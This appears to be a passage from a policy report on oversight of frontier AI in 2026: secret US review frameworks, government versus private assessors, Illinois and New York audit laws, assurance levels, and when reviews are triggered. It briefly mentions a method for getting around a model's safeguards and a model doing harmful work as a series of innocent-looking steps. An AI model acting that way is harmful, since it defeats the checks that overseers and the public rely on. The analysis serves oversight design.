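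Section 3 states that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models. A commentary in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that the president could not have created such a requirement by executive order anyway, because the order relies on no statute that would allow it and courts would quickly have blocked it. However, the disclaimer applies only to Section 3. The order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing legal authority, some of which the government used ten days later.

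### Voluntary in June 2026

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, reports that on June 12 the administration forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market. The administration used an export control order, according to De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*. Rasser put the models' worldwide absence at 18 days, while De Mooy counts 19.

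The administration then turned to OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 on June 26 in what looked like a cautious, limited preview. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted access under pressure from the administration, and that the government vetted the organizations that got the model. OpenAI complied but said publicly that this should not become "the long-term default". De Mooy says the restriction lasted two weeks.

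Commentators on both the right and the left concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. They include the Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The description is fair but incomplete. No published rule required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen a competitor lose two models and had good reason to agree. A real licensing statute would probably have been easier for the company in one respect, since it would normally provide written criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal.

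### A framework that stayed private

The agencies' 60-day deadline was August 1. On August 3 the White House announced that the framework was finished but did not release the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not say who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials then told a handful of companies invited to a meeting that they would not publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that companies outside the meeting might not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

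CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor a developer has to publish a review or even disclose that one took place. The public learned from Altman that OpenAI had submitted Astra. He called the process "productive", but outsiders cannot verify that.

The Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. De Mooy makes a more limited request that is harder to refuse. She accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that some tests must remain classified. But for decades the government has published, in its export rules, the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that make a product subject to control, while keeping its assessment methods secret. It could likewise publish a screening threshold and a timetable for AI. A developer would then know whether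 it was subject to review without learning how to pass the tests.

The government has given almost no explanation for the secrecy. It did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons, and CBS News asked repeatedly without success. In Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, a columnist makes a partial case for secrecy. He argues that the scheme's real use is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which may have offensive value and which any government would want to keep to itself. He also thinks officials have little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. This is a decent argument for keeping the benchmarks secret, but it doesn't explain why companies should have to guess at the deadlines.

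The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) listed unresolved questions about it in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. One is whether developers in the scheme may share models with foreign governments. If they may not, UK AISI could lose early access to American models.

No release seems to have followed by early December. On December 3 administration officials met the companies that signed the September accord, and the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines from that meeting concern the accord, not the June framework.

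### Public institutes and private assessors

Government testers have their clearest advantage where the dangerous facts are secret. SecureBio's biologists can judge whether Heron's answers are right, but they may not know which step made past weapons programs fail, because governments keep that classified. CAISI can bring in people who do know. The public then has to accept a conclusion without ever seeing the evidence, as it does with METR's redacted findings about Anthropic.

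Private assessors could also gain access to classified material if they had security clearances. Governments routinely clear the employees of defense contractors, and a statute could let them do the same for evaluators. OpenAI says it wants Congress to set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to highly sensitive information, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. Until assessors have clearances, Gottheimer is right that private laboratories can't do all of the government's work.

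His claim about capacity is weaker. CAISI gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Anthropic and Accenture's planned investment averages at least $200 million a year, or twenty times CAISI's allocation, although some of it may not pay for testing. Staff and computing power cost a lot. UK AISI's ten attempts at The Last Ones with Mythos Preview could have used a billion tokens in total, for one model on one test. Gottheimer's bill would give the reviews to the NSA, which is far larger than CAISI but whose specialists have other work.

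Public institutes should find it easier to be independent of the companies. A developer that dislikes a finding can't cut CAISI's budget. But CAISI still relies on the companies' goodwill for access, and the commerce secretary has made it the industry's main point of contact in government. Because it is supposed to help companies as well as test them, it has some reason to be gentle. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, but a company might do that whether the testing was strict or lenient.

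Private assessors are much less exposed to politicians than a government institute like CAISI is. In April 2026 CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired. The replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has run the center as well. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously, so readers can't weigh their motives. Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury a finding, while others think that closer ties to the president could bring the center influence and money.

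The president has also set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. The director of national intelligence leads the force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

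### Why neither is enough alone

One reason for government review is secret knowledge, and another is that a government can act on what it learns. A government can warn hospitals, fix its own systems and arrange for infrastructure operators to get a model before criminals do, none of which METR could organize. It also has a duty to people who are not the developer's customers and have no say in a private evaluator's contract.

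The main argument against relying on government alone is that it gives officials too much power over companies. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that an administration that controls whether a company can sell its model can extract concessions. It might begin with reasonable safety demands and later ask for changes to what the model will say. The administration showed in June that it could keep models off the market, and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes its interventions that month as case by case and without clear rules.

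A sole government tester could also settle too early on a poor test. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process yet for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even for a task as simple as booking a flight. An evaluator who checks only that the agent made the right booking can miss a serious mistake along the way. While the methods are this unsettled, several groups trying different ones will probably find more problems than a single agency would.

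Having both private and government assessors is useful partly because different people can pressure them. A company can hint that it won't invite METR back, and a president can replace CAISI's director. It would be harder to silence both about the same model, provided each can publish. CAISI currently publishes no results, so the United States mostly lacks this protection.

### When a company refuses

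Suppose Calder declines to let CAISI test Heron. CAISI cannot demand a copy, fine Calder or delay the release. It could announce the refusal if its superiors allowed it, and some customers might care. It could also wait for the release and test the public version like any other user. But that version's outer filters would hide part of what Heron can do, and anyone who knew how to defeat them would already have access.

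Now suppose Calder cooperates, CAISI finds that Heron can take over a corporate network, and Calder releases the model unchanged. An institute that publishes its findings can still warn possible victims, as UK AISI did in April. The warning helps companies that act on it, but does little for a small hospital with no security staff. An institute that doesn't publish can tell only Calder, which already knows, and other parts of the government.

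Those other parts of government may have real powers, but an export control order is a crude response to a test result. It can remove a model from every customer in the world when a better filter might fix the problem. The officials who decide whether to issue one may also act for reasons unrelated to the test, or not act at all. A legislature can give the tester legal powers of its own, as the American AI Security Act would do for the NSA and as EU law already does for the European Commission. Without them, an institute gets access only while companies expect refusing a test to harm them more than taking it. American companies had reason to expect that after June 2026 because of what the administration had done to Anthropic, but CAISI has no control over whether the administration does so again.

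## Deciding what the law makes the assessor examine

A law that requires assessment has to specify what the assessor examines. The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act created a yearly audit, but accounts of that audit differ considerably.

Levi and colleagues, writing for the law firm Skadden, describe an audit of developers' compliance, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it an "annual compliance audit". Other firms describe a broader audit. DLA Piper (2026) refers to audits of AI models, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) to "safety audits of frontier AI models", and Hooper Lundy to audits "evaluating model risks, safety controls, and mitigation measures". The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* reports that the Act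 enables "independent inspections of AI systems". Under the first interpretation, an outsider reads Calder's files every year, while under the second, an outsider tests Heron.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

The answer is in Section 10(d), where the Illinois General Assembly requires a large frontier developer to retain a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The auditor checks compliance, and only with Section 10. That section requires the developer to:

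- publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year;
- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model;
- send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework;
- redact published documents only for the reasons the Act allows.

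The audit therefore covers more than the framework but less than the whole Act. It leaves out the duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, the yearly disclosure statement and fee, and the protections for whistleblowers. If Calder lost control of Heron, somebody was hurt, and Calder waited ten days to tell the state, it would violate Section 15, but no auditor has to check compliance with that section. The auditor might notice anyway, because the framework must describe how Calder responds to such incidents.

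One clause, in Section 17, supports a wider reading. It lets a developer follow a federal law in place of the Illinois Act if the state has designated that law as equivalent. To qualify, the federal law must require outside audits of risk assessment and of "critical safety incident reporting" that are at least substantially equivalent to the audits Illinois requires. This suggests the drafters thought the Illinois audit covered incident reporting. But Section 17 only sets a test for federal laws, and a court would probably give more weight to the clause that creates the audit. A state that copies the Illinois text could remove the doubt by listing the sections the audit covers.

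The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to have a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. The Act doesn't specify what period the first audit covers or when the auditor must finish. Calder could apparently hire an auditor in December 2028 and still comply for that year, and the public might see nothing until well into 2029.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. "Generally accepted auditing standards" is an accounting term for rules on planning an audit, gathering evidence and reporting. These rules don't set a required level of safety for a model. Brundage and colleagues write that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. An Illinois auditor can work without such criteria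 because Section 10 and the company's own framework provide the ones the audit uses.

### Access, publication and penalties

The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published under the Act. This is a strong right to documents, but the Act doesn't mention access to the model or interviews with staff. An auditor could argue that interviews are necessary because the report must assess whether the senior people responsible for compliance have real power, which is hard to judge from an organization chart. The Act doesn't say who decides if the developer disagrees.

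Employees may also hesitate to volunteer information. The Act forbids contracts and policies that stop safety staff from reporting serious dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't extend this protection to reports made to the auditor. Calder could apparently copy OpenAI's rule that Apollo Research's staff may speak freely only with pre-approved employees. But Calder probably couldn't punish an employee who told the auditor about a violation, because the Act also amends the state's Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for disclosing violations in good faith, and the amendment doesn't limit whom the employee may tell.

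To protect its secrets, the developer may make the auditor work on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. These precautions are reasonable for files that a competitor would pay a lot to see, but they make it harder to audit properly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their work well enough for another auditor to reproduce it, and an auditor who can't keep notes will struggle to produce that record.

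The report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10, and describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, explain the method and the kinds of information they reviewed, and be signed by the lead auditor. The words "substantially" and "material" leave room for judgment. If Calder promised 200 tests and ran 198, the auditor could reasonably not mention the two missing tests.

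Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. The developer chooses the redactions and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy permits. METR had a better right at Anthropic, where it could disclose in its own words whether its findings depended on redacted material.

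State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copy on the same grounds, and Section 10 gives them no right to the unredacted version. The legislature evidently expected them to have one sometimes, because the Act elsewhere exempts any unredacted report that officials hold from public records requests. They might get it in a lawsuit or from a company that volunteers it. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. Next year's auditor could check whether this year's redactions were necessary, because the redaction rules are part of Section 10.

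The main penalties apply if a large developer skips the audit, fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident on time or breaks its own framework. An unfavorable audit report is not itself a violation, so the Attorney General would have to prove the underlying breach, perhaps starting from a redacted report. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that must be audited.

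### Whether anyone outside must test a model

The Illinois Act doesn't require anyone outside the company to test a model. Section 10 mentions outside testers in two places. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The transparency report must summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer could meet the first requirement by writing that it relies on its own staff, and the second by writing that no outsiders were involved.

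Illinois modeled much of its Act on California's SB 53, which has the same two clauses. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, says that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. An Illinois court could interpret the same words more strictly, but the text does not require it to.

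Such a law makes outside testing compulsory only when a company commits to it in its framework. If Calder's framework promises a biology laboratory 20 business days with every new model, Calder must provide them, the auditor must check that it did, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if the laboratory gets only four days. The day SecureBio lost in its work on Astra would matter under such a law only if OpenAI had put the promised five days in its framework.

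An auditor might still want to test the model, because Section 10 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If Calder claims that Heron can't help build a weapon, the auditor could check by asking Heron for that help. But the Act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor can usually decide whether the claim violated Section 10 by reading the results Calder had when it made the claim. Skadden and Latham therefore describe the audit accurately, unlike the accounts that have outsiders inspecting models.

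### A company that promises little

Suppose Marl, a competitor of Calder, also qualifies as a large frontier developer and wants an easy audit. Its framework covers all ten subjects that Section 10 lists. Marl has considered national and international standards and adopts those it finds useful. It treats a model as dangerous only if the model can guide an untrained person through every step of making a biological weapon. It checks for this once before release, with 20 written questions, and the head of safety reads the results. If a model fails, Marl will "consider appropriate safeguards". Marl doesn't use outside evaluators.

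The auditor finds the 20 questions, the dated answers and the head of safety's signature, and confirms that Marl's controls ensure these steps are followed. Marl has substantially complied and publishes a summary saying so. But nobody has found out whether 20 questions are enough to detect the danger, or how much the model would help a trained microbiologist.

Calder has promised to run 500 questions and to give two outside laboratories 20 days each. Training finishes late, so one laboratory gets only 16 days. The auditor records a material deviation, and Calder risks a penalty. Calder ends up with a worse report than a company that did far less to find out whether its model was dangerous.

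Marl would have to promise something. A framework that left out one of the ten subjects would violate Section 10. The Act also defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so general statements of intent might not qualify. And since Marl has to publish the framework, a careful customer can see how little it commits Marl to. But the auditor's recommendations are meant to improve compliance, and no clause requires the auditor to judge whether Marl's threshold is too high. The assessment of internal controls comes closest. An auditor could use it to point out that the framework gives Marl's controls very little to enforce, but might lose the contract for doing so.

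### How audit clauses disappeared from two state laws

California had considered a more demanding audit in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess their models and put reasonable safeguards in place before release, subject to third-party audits. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. An auditor would have had to apply a standard that the company did not write. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a working group, which recommended third-party assessment in June 2025.

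SB 53 took up that recommendation in a weaker form. In July 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's author agreed to yearly audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. The committee's analysis supported the change partly by saying, apparently mistakenly, that the RAISE Act just passed by New York's legislature required audits. As introduced, the RAISE Act would have required outside auditors to verify compliance and report yearly to the attorney general, according to MultiState. But MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reports that amendments removed the requirement before the bill passed, after concerns about its cost and effectiveness.

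California's bill contained an audit clause for less than two months. Legislators had removed it by September "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly committee. The same round of changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued at the time that removing audits made OpenAI's complaints about regulation stifling innovation look even weaker. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records. The dropped clause was modest, since it measured companies only against their own protocols and would not have taken effect for more than four years. A legislature should therefore expect resistance even to a narrow audit.

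The July version of SB 53 would also have required developers to publish how much time and access outside testers had before release, whether the testers were independent, and what limits the company placed on their work or on what they could disclose. The enacted law, like the Illinois Act, requires developers to disclose only the extent of the testers' involvement. The stronger rule would have put almost no burden on companies and would have let readers judge how far to trust each outside test.

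New York's legislature returned to the subject on May 15, 2026, when Senator Gounardes introduced a bill to add yearly verification to the RAISE Act. The New York State Senate (2026) sent the bill, S10373, to its Committee on Internet and Technology, and the New York State Assembly sent a matching bill to its own science and technology committee. A third-party verifier would examine:

- whether the developer complied with its framework;
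- where the framework needs more clarity or detail to make compliance easier to assess;
- whether the developer's redactions were lawful;
- whether its statements to the public or the government about catastrophic risk conflict with the verifier's findings.

The New York verifier could report that Marl's promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is too vague to check. An Illinois auditor has no clear duty to report this. But the New York bill would not instruct the verifier to say that 20 questions are too few. The bill is stronger than the Illinois Act on disclosure. The attorney general and the office that administers the RAISE Act could inspect the unredacted report, and the verifier, not the company, would publish the summary. The same office would also set the level of access by regulation and review its rules every year.

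### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues proposed a much wider scope in January 2026, six months before Illinois acted. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, applicable law and industry best practices. Marl would do badly in the comparison with best practices. The audits would also cover harms that the California and New York laws omit, such as emotional dependence on AI systems and help with self-harm.

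They want auditors to examine the company as a whole because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest, which they call an "abstraction error". Suppose an auditor correctly finds that the public version of Heron is safe. The finding would not cover a more capable model that only Calder's staff use, and it could be out of date a week later if Calder loosened one of Heron's filters or gave Heron a new tool. Heron might refuse a harmful request in a chat window but carry it out as a series of innocent-looking steps when it works with other software. Calder might also guard its public service well but leave the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) where a thief could copy them and run Heron without filters. An auditor therefore has to look at the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how people inside it make decisions.

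Such an audit could take three weeks or three years. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence a finding deserves. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model through an API, with filters on and off; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring failures in safeguards | Abilities that only sophisticated testing brings out; differences between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
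| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to model internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, with authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
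| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for anything outside the tests. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests to check the results. The auditor also confirms that the model under examination is the one customers use, by means of statistical signatures, which are patterns in a model's output that help identify it. SecureBio seems to have had no such confirmation for GPT-5.6 Sol.

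An AAL-3 auditor follows major decisions as the company makes them and tracks how it uses its computing power. Suppose Calder's chips can perform 10^27 operations in a quarter, but its records account for only 7 × 10^26. The missing 3 × 10^26 operations would be enough to train a model at three times the states' threshold. The chips may have been idle, but the auditor now knows to ask about them. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that the company is actively trying to deceive. For this level, Brundage and colleagues borrow from the verification of arms control treaties, and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check that each is complying with an agreement on AI.

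They consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice, and they count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage among the first audits at that level. Most outside evaluators had far less access, often only that of an ordinary user. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible in the first half of 2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

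The voluntary work of 2026 mostly matches the forecast for AAL-2. METR's test of Sol looks like AAL-1. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came close to the access that AAL-2 requires, although METR was not mainly studying whether Anthropic's safeguards worked. OpenAI's embedded assessors fall short of AAL-2 because of limits on whom they may interview.

The Illinois audit doesn't fit any of the four assurance levels. Its auditor reads the governance records that AAL-2 calls for but doesn't have to interact with a model, which even AAL-1 requires. The Act also doesn't require the auditor to state a level of confidence, so a finding of substantial compliance could rest on three days of reading or three months. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its assurance level, which a legislature could require at very little cost.

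### How much access an assessor needs

The access an assessor needs depends on the claim being checked. Checking that Heron refuses dangerous requests takes little more than an API and enough time. To check that Heron could not help with a weapon even if its safeguards failed, the assessor needs a version without safeguards, and perhaps permission to train it further, as a determined criminal might. Checking that Calder ran its tests before deciding to release requires logs, meeting notes and conversations with the people who were there. To check that Calder has no other dangerous model, the assessor needs records of how its chips were used.

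Under a phrase like "all materials reasonably necessary", access usefully varies with the auditor's task, but an auditor with a narrow task can request little. Illinois's auditors will have trouble demanding a version of Heron without safeguards, because they don't need one to check whether Calder followed its framework. A lawmaker who wants assessors to have deep access therefore has to widen their task too.

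Deep access is risky for the developer, because a leak could give a competitor valuable research or give a criminal the means to bypass Heron's filters. Companies planning a merger manage a similar risk by letting a separate team examine sensitive files in an isolated "clean room", so that the people who set prices never see a competitor's data. AI auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. The assessor also needs protection from the developer, because a company that sees the test questions can train its model to answer them. Anthropic and UK AISI have tested software from OpenMined that runs an evaluation inside secure hardware and keeps each side's secrets from the other, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

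Companies may still refuse access. In established practice, a financial auditor who can't get enough evidence says so in the formal opinion or declines to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company withholds access without a good reason. The Illinois Act has no such rule, but it requires the auditor to describe the nature of the information reviewed, so a persistent auditor could at least record what was missing, subject to the developer's redactions. New York's bill would let the state fix the level of access in advance, which should prevent some of these disputes.

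### Narrow or wide

The best argument for a narrow audit is that people can agree on the result. Two competent auditors who read the same files should reach the same conclusion about whether Calder gave a laboratory 20 days, and a court can review that conclusion. The state doesn't need its own theory of what makes a model safe. It also avoids writing into law a test that may soon stop working, as METR's time horizon did with Sol.

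But Marl passes, and its customers may misunderstand what the audit checked. Financial auditors have long struggled with an "expectations gap", in which the public thinks an audit guarantees there was no fraud while auditors promise much less. Illinois has already created such a gap. According to MeriTalk, the governor's office described the new requirement as regular "safety audits" of AI systems. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) more carefully describes a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. A hospital that hears "safety audit" might trust Marl's model more after the audit, even though nobody has learned anything new about the model.

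A wide audit could expose the weakness of Marl's framework, but for now the result would depend heavily on the auditor. If Illinois required an opinion on whether a company's safeguards are adequate, one auditor might insist on 500 questions and another accept 20, and Marl would hire the second. If the Attorney General then sued over inadequate safeguards, Marl could produce the auditor's signed opinion that they were adequate. Such an audit could leave the public worse off than a narrow one, because an expert would have endorsed Marl's weak framework.

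The choice is less stark than this, because many questions in a wide audit have factual answers. An auditor doesn't have to decide what counts as safe to find out whether the tested model is the one on sale, whether the company's results hold up when someone else repeats the tests, and how long outside testers had to work. Checking the first two requires access to the model, at roughly AAL-2. If the estimate of about $1 million is close to right, a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford it.

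A legislature could add these questions to the Illinois list now and attach penalties to them, as it does to the rest. It could also require the auditor to comment on whether the framework is strong enough, with no penalty until agreed criteria exist. Marl would still comply, since its 20 answers are genuine and reproducible, but its published report would include the opinion of an auditor who had seen the files and thought 20 questions were too few.

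## Deciding when assessment must happen

Even an auditor with a broad assignment and full access can arrive too late to prevent harm, so a law has to specify what triggers an assessment. Illinois requires one audit a year. The American AI Security Act, the House bill on federal review, makes a model's release the trigger. A legislature could also require assessment when a company's own staff start working with a model, or throughout training and use.

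### A fixed date

A yearly audit works well for checking how a company behaves over time. If Calder skipped a promised test in March, its records should still show that the following January. Auditors can plan their staffing, and no release has to wait for them. But a model may be in use for most of a year before an auditor looks at anything connected with it. The company also knows the audit date in advance and can tidy up beforehand.

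The table shows how long the wait would be for six of Anthropic's 2026 releases, assuming an audit on January 1, 2027. The last two columns show when a government review would have had to begin for Anthropic to keep its actual release dates.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Days until the January audit | Start of a 30-day review | Start of a 60-day review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February 5 | 330 | January 6 | December 7, 2025 |
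| Fable 5 | June 9 | 206 | May 10 | April 10 |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | 161 | June 24 | May 25 |
| Fable 5.1 | September 1 | 122 | August 2 | July 3 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22 | 101 | August 23 | July 24 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 (announced) | 95 | August 29 | July 30 |

The average wait is 169 days. By January, Anthropic had also released newer versions of three of the six (Opus 4.6, Fable 5 and Opus 5), so some of the records the auditor checked would be for models that customers may have stopped using.

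Auditing more often would shorten the wait for only some models. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the House draft of June 2026, would require audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A second audit on July 1 would cut the average wait to 108 days, but all of that reduction would come from Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. The other four models came out after July 1 and would wait as long as before.

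### Review before release

Release is the last point when a developer can fix a model before the public uses it. Regulators can also easily tell when it happens, since a company can't sell a model publicly in secret. A review at this point can find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in the version that customers will get.

An assessment before release can't find what changes or comes to light afterwards. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, and three days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took it off the market. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, attributes the controls to a method for getting around the model's safeguards. A longer review before release might have found the same weakness, but if it hadn't, a law with no trigger for assessment after release would not have required anyone to look again.

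The American AI Security Act uses this trigger. Gottheimer and Lawler announced the bill on September 18 and introduced it on November 10. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the rules for covered models with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Before releasing a covered model or deploying a substantially modified version, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

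The NSA would have 30 days, with a single 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the midterms. That may help the bill, whose lead sponsor is a Democrat.

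The NSA would have to run several reviews at once, and longer reviews would overlap more. If every review took 30 days, three of Anthropic's would have been open at once from August 29 to August 31. With 60-day reviews, three would have been open at once for 33 days, from July 30 to August 31, and at least one would have been open every day from April 10 to September 27. The review of Opus 5.5 would have had to start on the day Anthropic released Opus 5. If Opus 5.5 wasn't ready by then, its release would have slipped.

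Six companies working at this pace would send the NSA 36 models in less than eight months. CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations in total by May 2026. The NSA is much larger, but it would need many more people who can test AI models than CAISI has had.

### If the agency runs out of time

Suppose the NSA can handle only two of Anthropic's models at a time. In the 60-day version of the calendar, it could not start on Sonnet 5.5 until September 1, with 27 of the 60 days left. If it didn't finish in time, the bill would let Anthropic release the model anyway.

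This rule gives the NSA a strong reason to finish on time. But an official who is still unsure on day 59 can send a long list of recommendations instead of letting the deadline pass. The developer generally has to carry these out before release, which would keep the model off the market until the work was done, so the 60-day limit on the review doesn't limit the total delay. A developer would need to know who decides whether it has done enough, and how quickly that decision will come.

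The developer can benefit if the NSA can't finish its review. Calder might send disorganized records, answer questions slowly, or submit three models in the week before Christmas. A company that wants government contracts, or remembers what happened to Fable 5, might not risk annoying the agency, but a company with less at stake might try these tactics.

A legislature can reduce both problems by defining which days count toward the 30-day limit. The period could start once the developer has supplied a complete file, with the NSA allowed a week to say what is missing. It could pause while the developer owes the agency an answer, but not while the agency prepares new questions. If the deadline still passed without a conclusion, the NSA could say so publicly, so that customers didn't assume it had given approval, and finish the review after release.

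The opposite rule, which bars a model's release until the agency approves it, would prevent the release of unreviewed models. But it would also let officials block a product by doing nothing, without giving a reason that a court could examine. Companies have good grounds to fear this after the unexplained restrictions of June 2026. Gottheimer's rule seems better if the NSA has enough staff. If it doesn't, the agency would miss deadlines most often when several powerful models arrived in the same week.

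### What counts as a new model

The table treats all six releases as needing a review. Under a law that covers "new or substantially modified" models, a company could dispute whether some of them do. California uses that phrase for its release reports but doesn't define it. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, a summary of the June House draft from Rep. Trahan's office, lists "substantial modification" and "material modification" as separate terms, so the drafters evidently saw a need to distinguish between sizes of change.

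Version numbers are no help in deciding when an assessment is due, because the company picks them. Calder could avoid a review by calling a major upgrade "Heron 1.0.1". UK AISI tested two checkpoints that were both named Claude Mythos Preview, and only the later one could finish the simulated attack on industrial equipment.

Added computing power is easier to measure. Calder used 3 × 10^26 operations to train Heron, so a rule with a 10% threshold would require a new review after another 3 × 10^25 operations. Calder would know in advance whether it needed one. However, a small amount of further training on virology data could make Heron much more dangerous without coming near the threshold.

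Test results are closer to what the public cares about, but Calder would have to test each update to learn whether the law required a full review. A short, fixed set of tests could solve this. Calder would run them on every update and report the scores, and a large jump would trigger a full review. Because Calder would run these tests itself, someone else would occasionally have to repeat them.

Some changes make a model more dangerous without altering the model itself. Calder could loosen a filter, connect Heron to new software, or let it work ten times longer on each task. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached UK AISI's token limit, so a larger token allowance alone can make a model more capable. A definition that covers only changes to the model would miss these, but a lawmaker can list them as separate triggers for assessment.

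The law should compare each update with the last version that somebody assessed. If it compares each update with the previous release instead, Calder can add 4% more training ten times without ever reaching the 10% threshold, although Heron will have had about 48% more training than the version the NSA saw.

If the definition were so broad that every weekly repair needed 30 days of review, Calder would leave known faults in place to avoid the wait. A fix that only strengthens a safeguard should go out at once, with a notice to the agency. Related models could also share a review. Anthropic announced Sonnet 5.5 six days after releasing Opus 5.5. If the two share most of their training, the NSA could examine them together and concentrate on the differences.

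### The attack on Hugging Face

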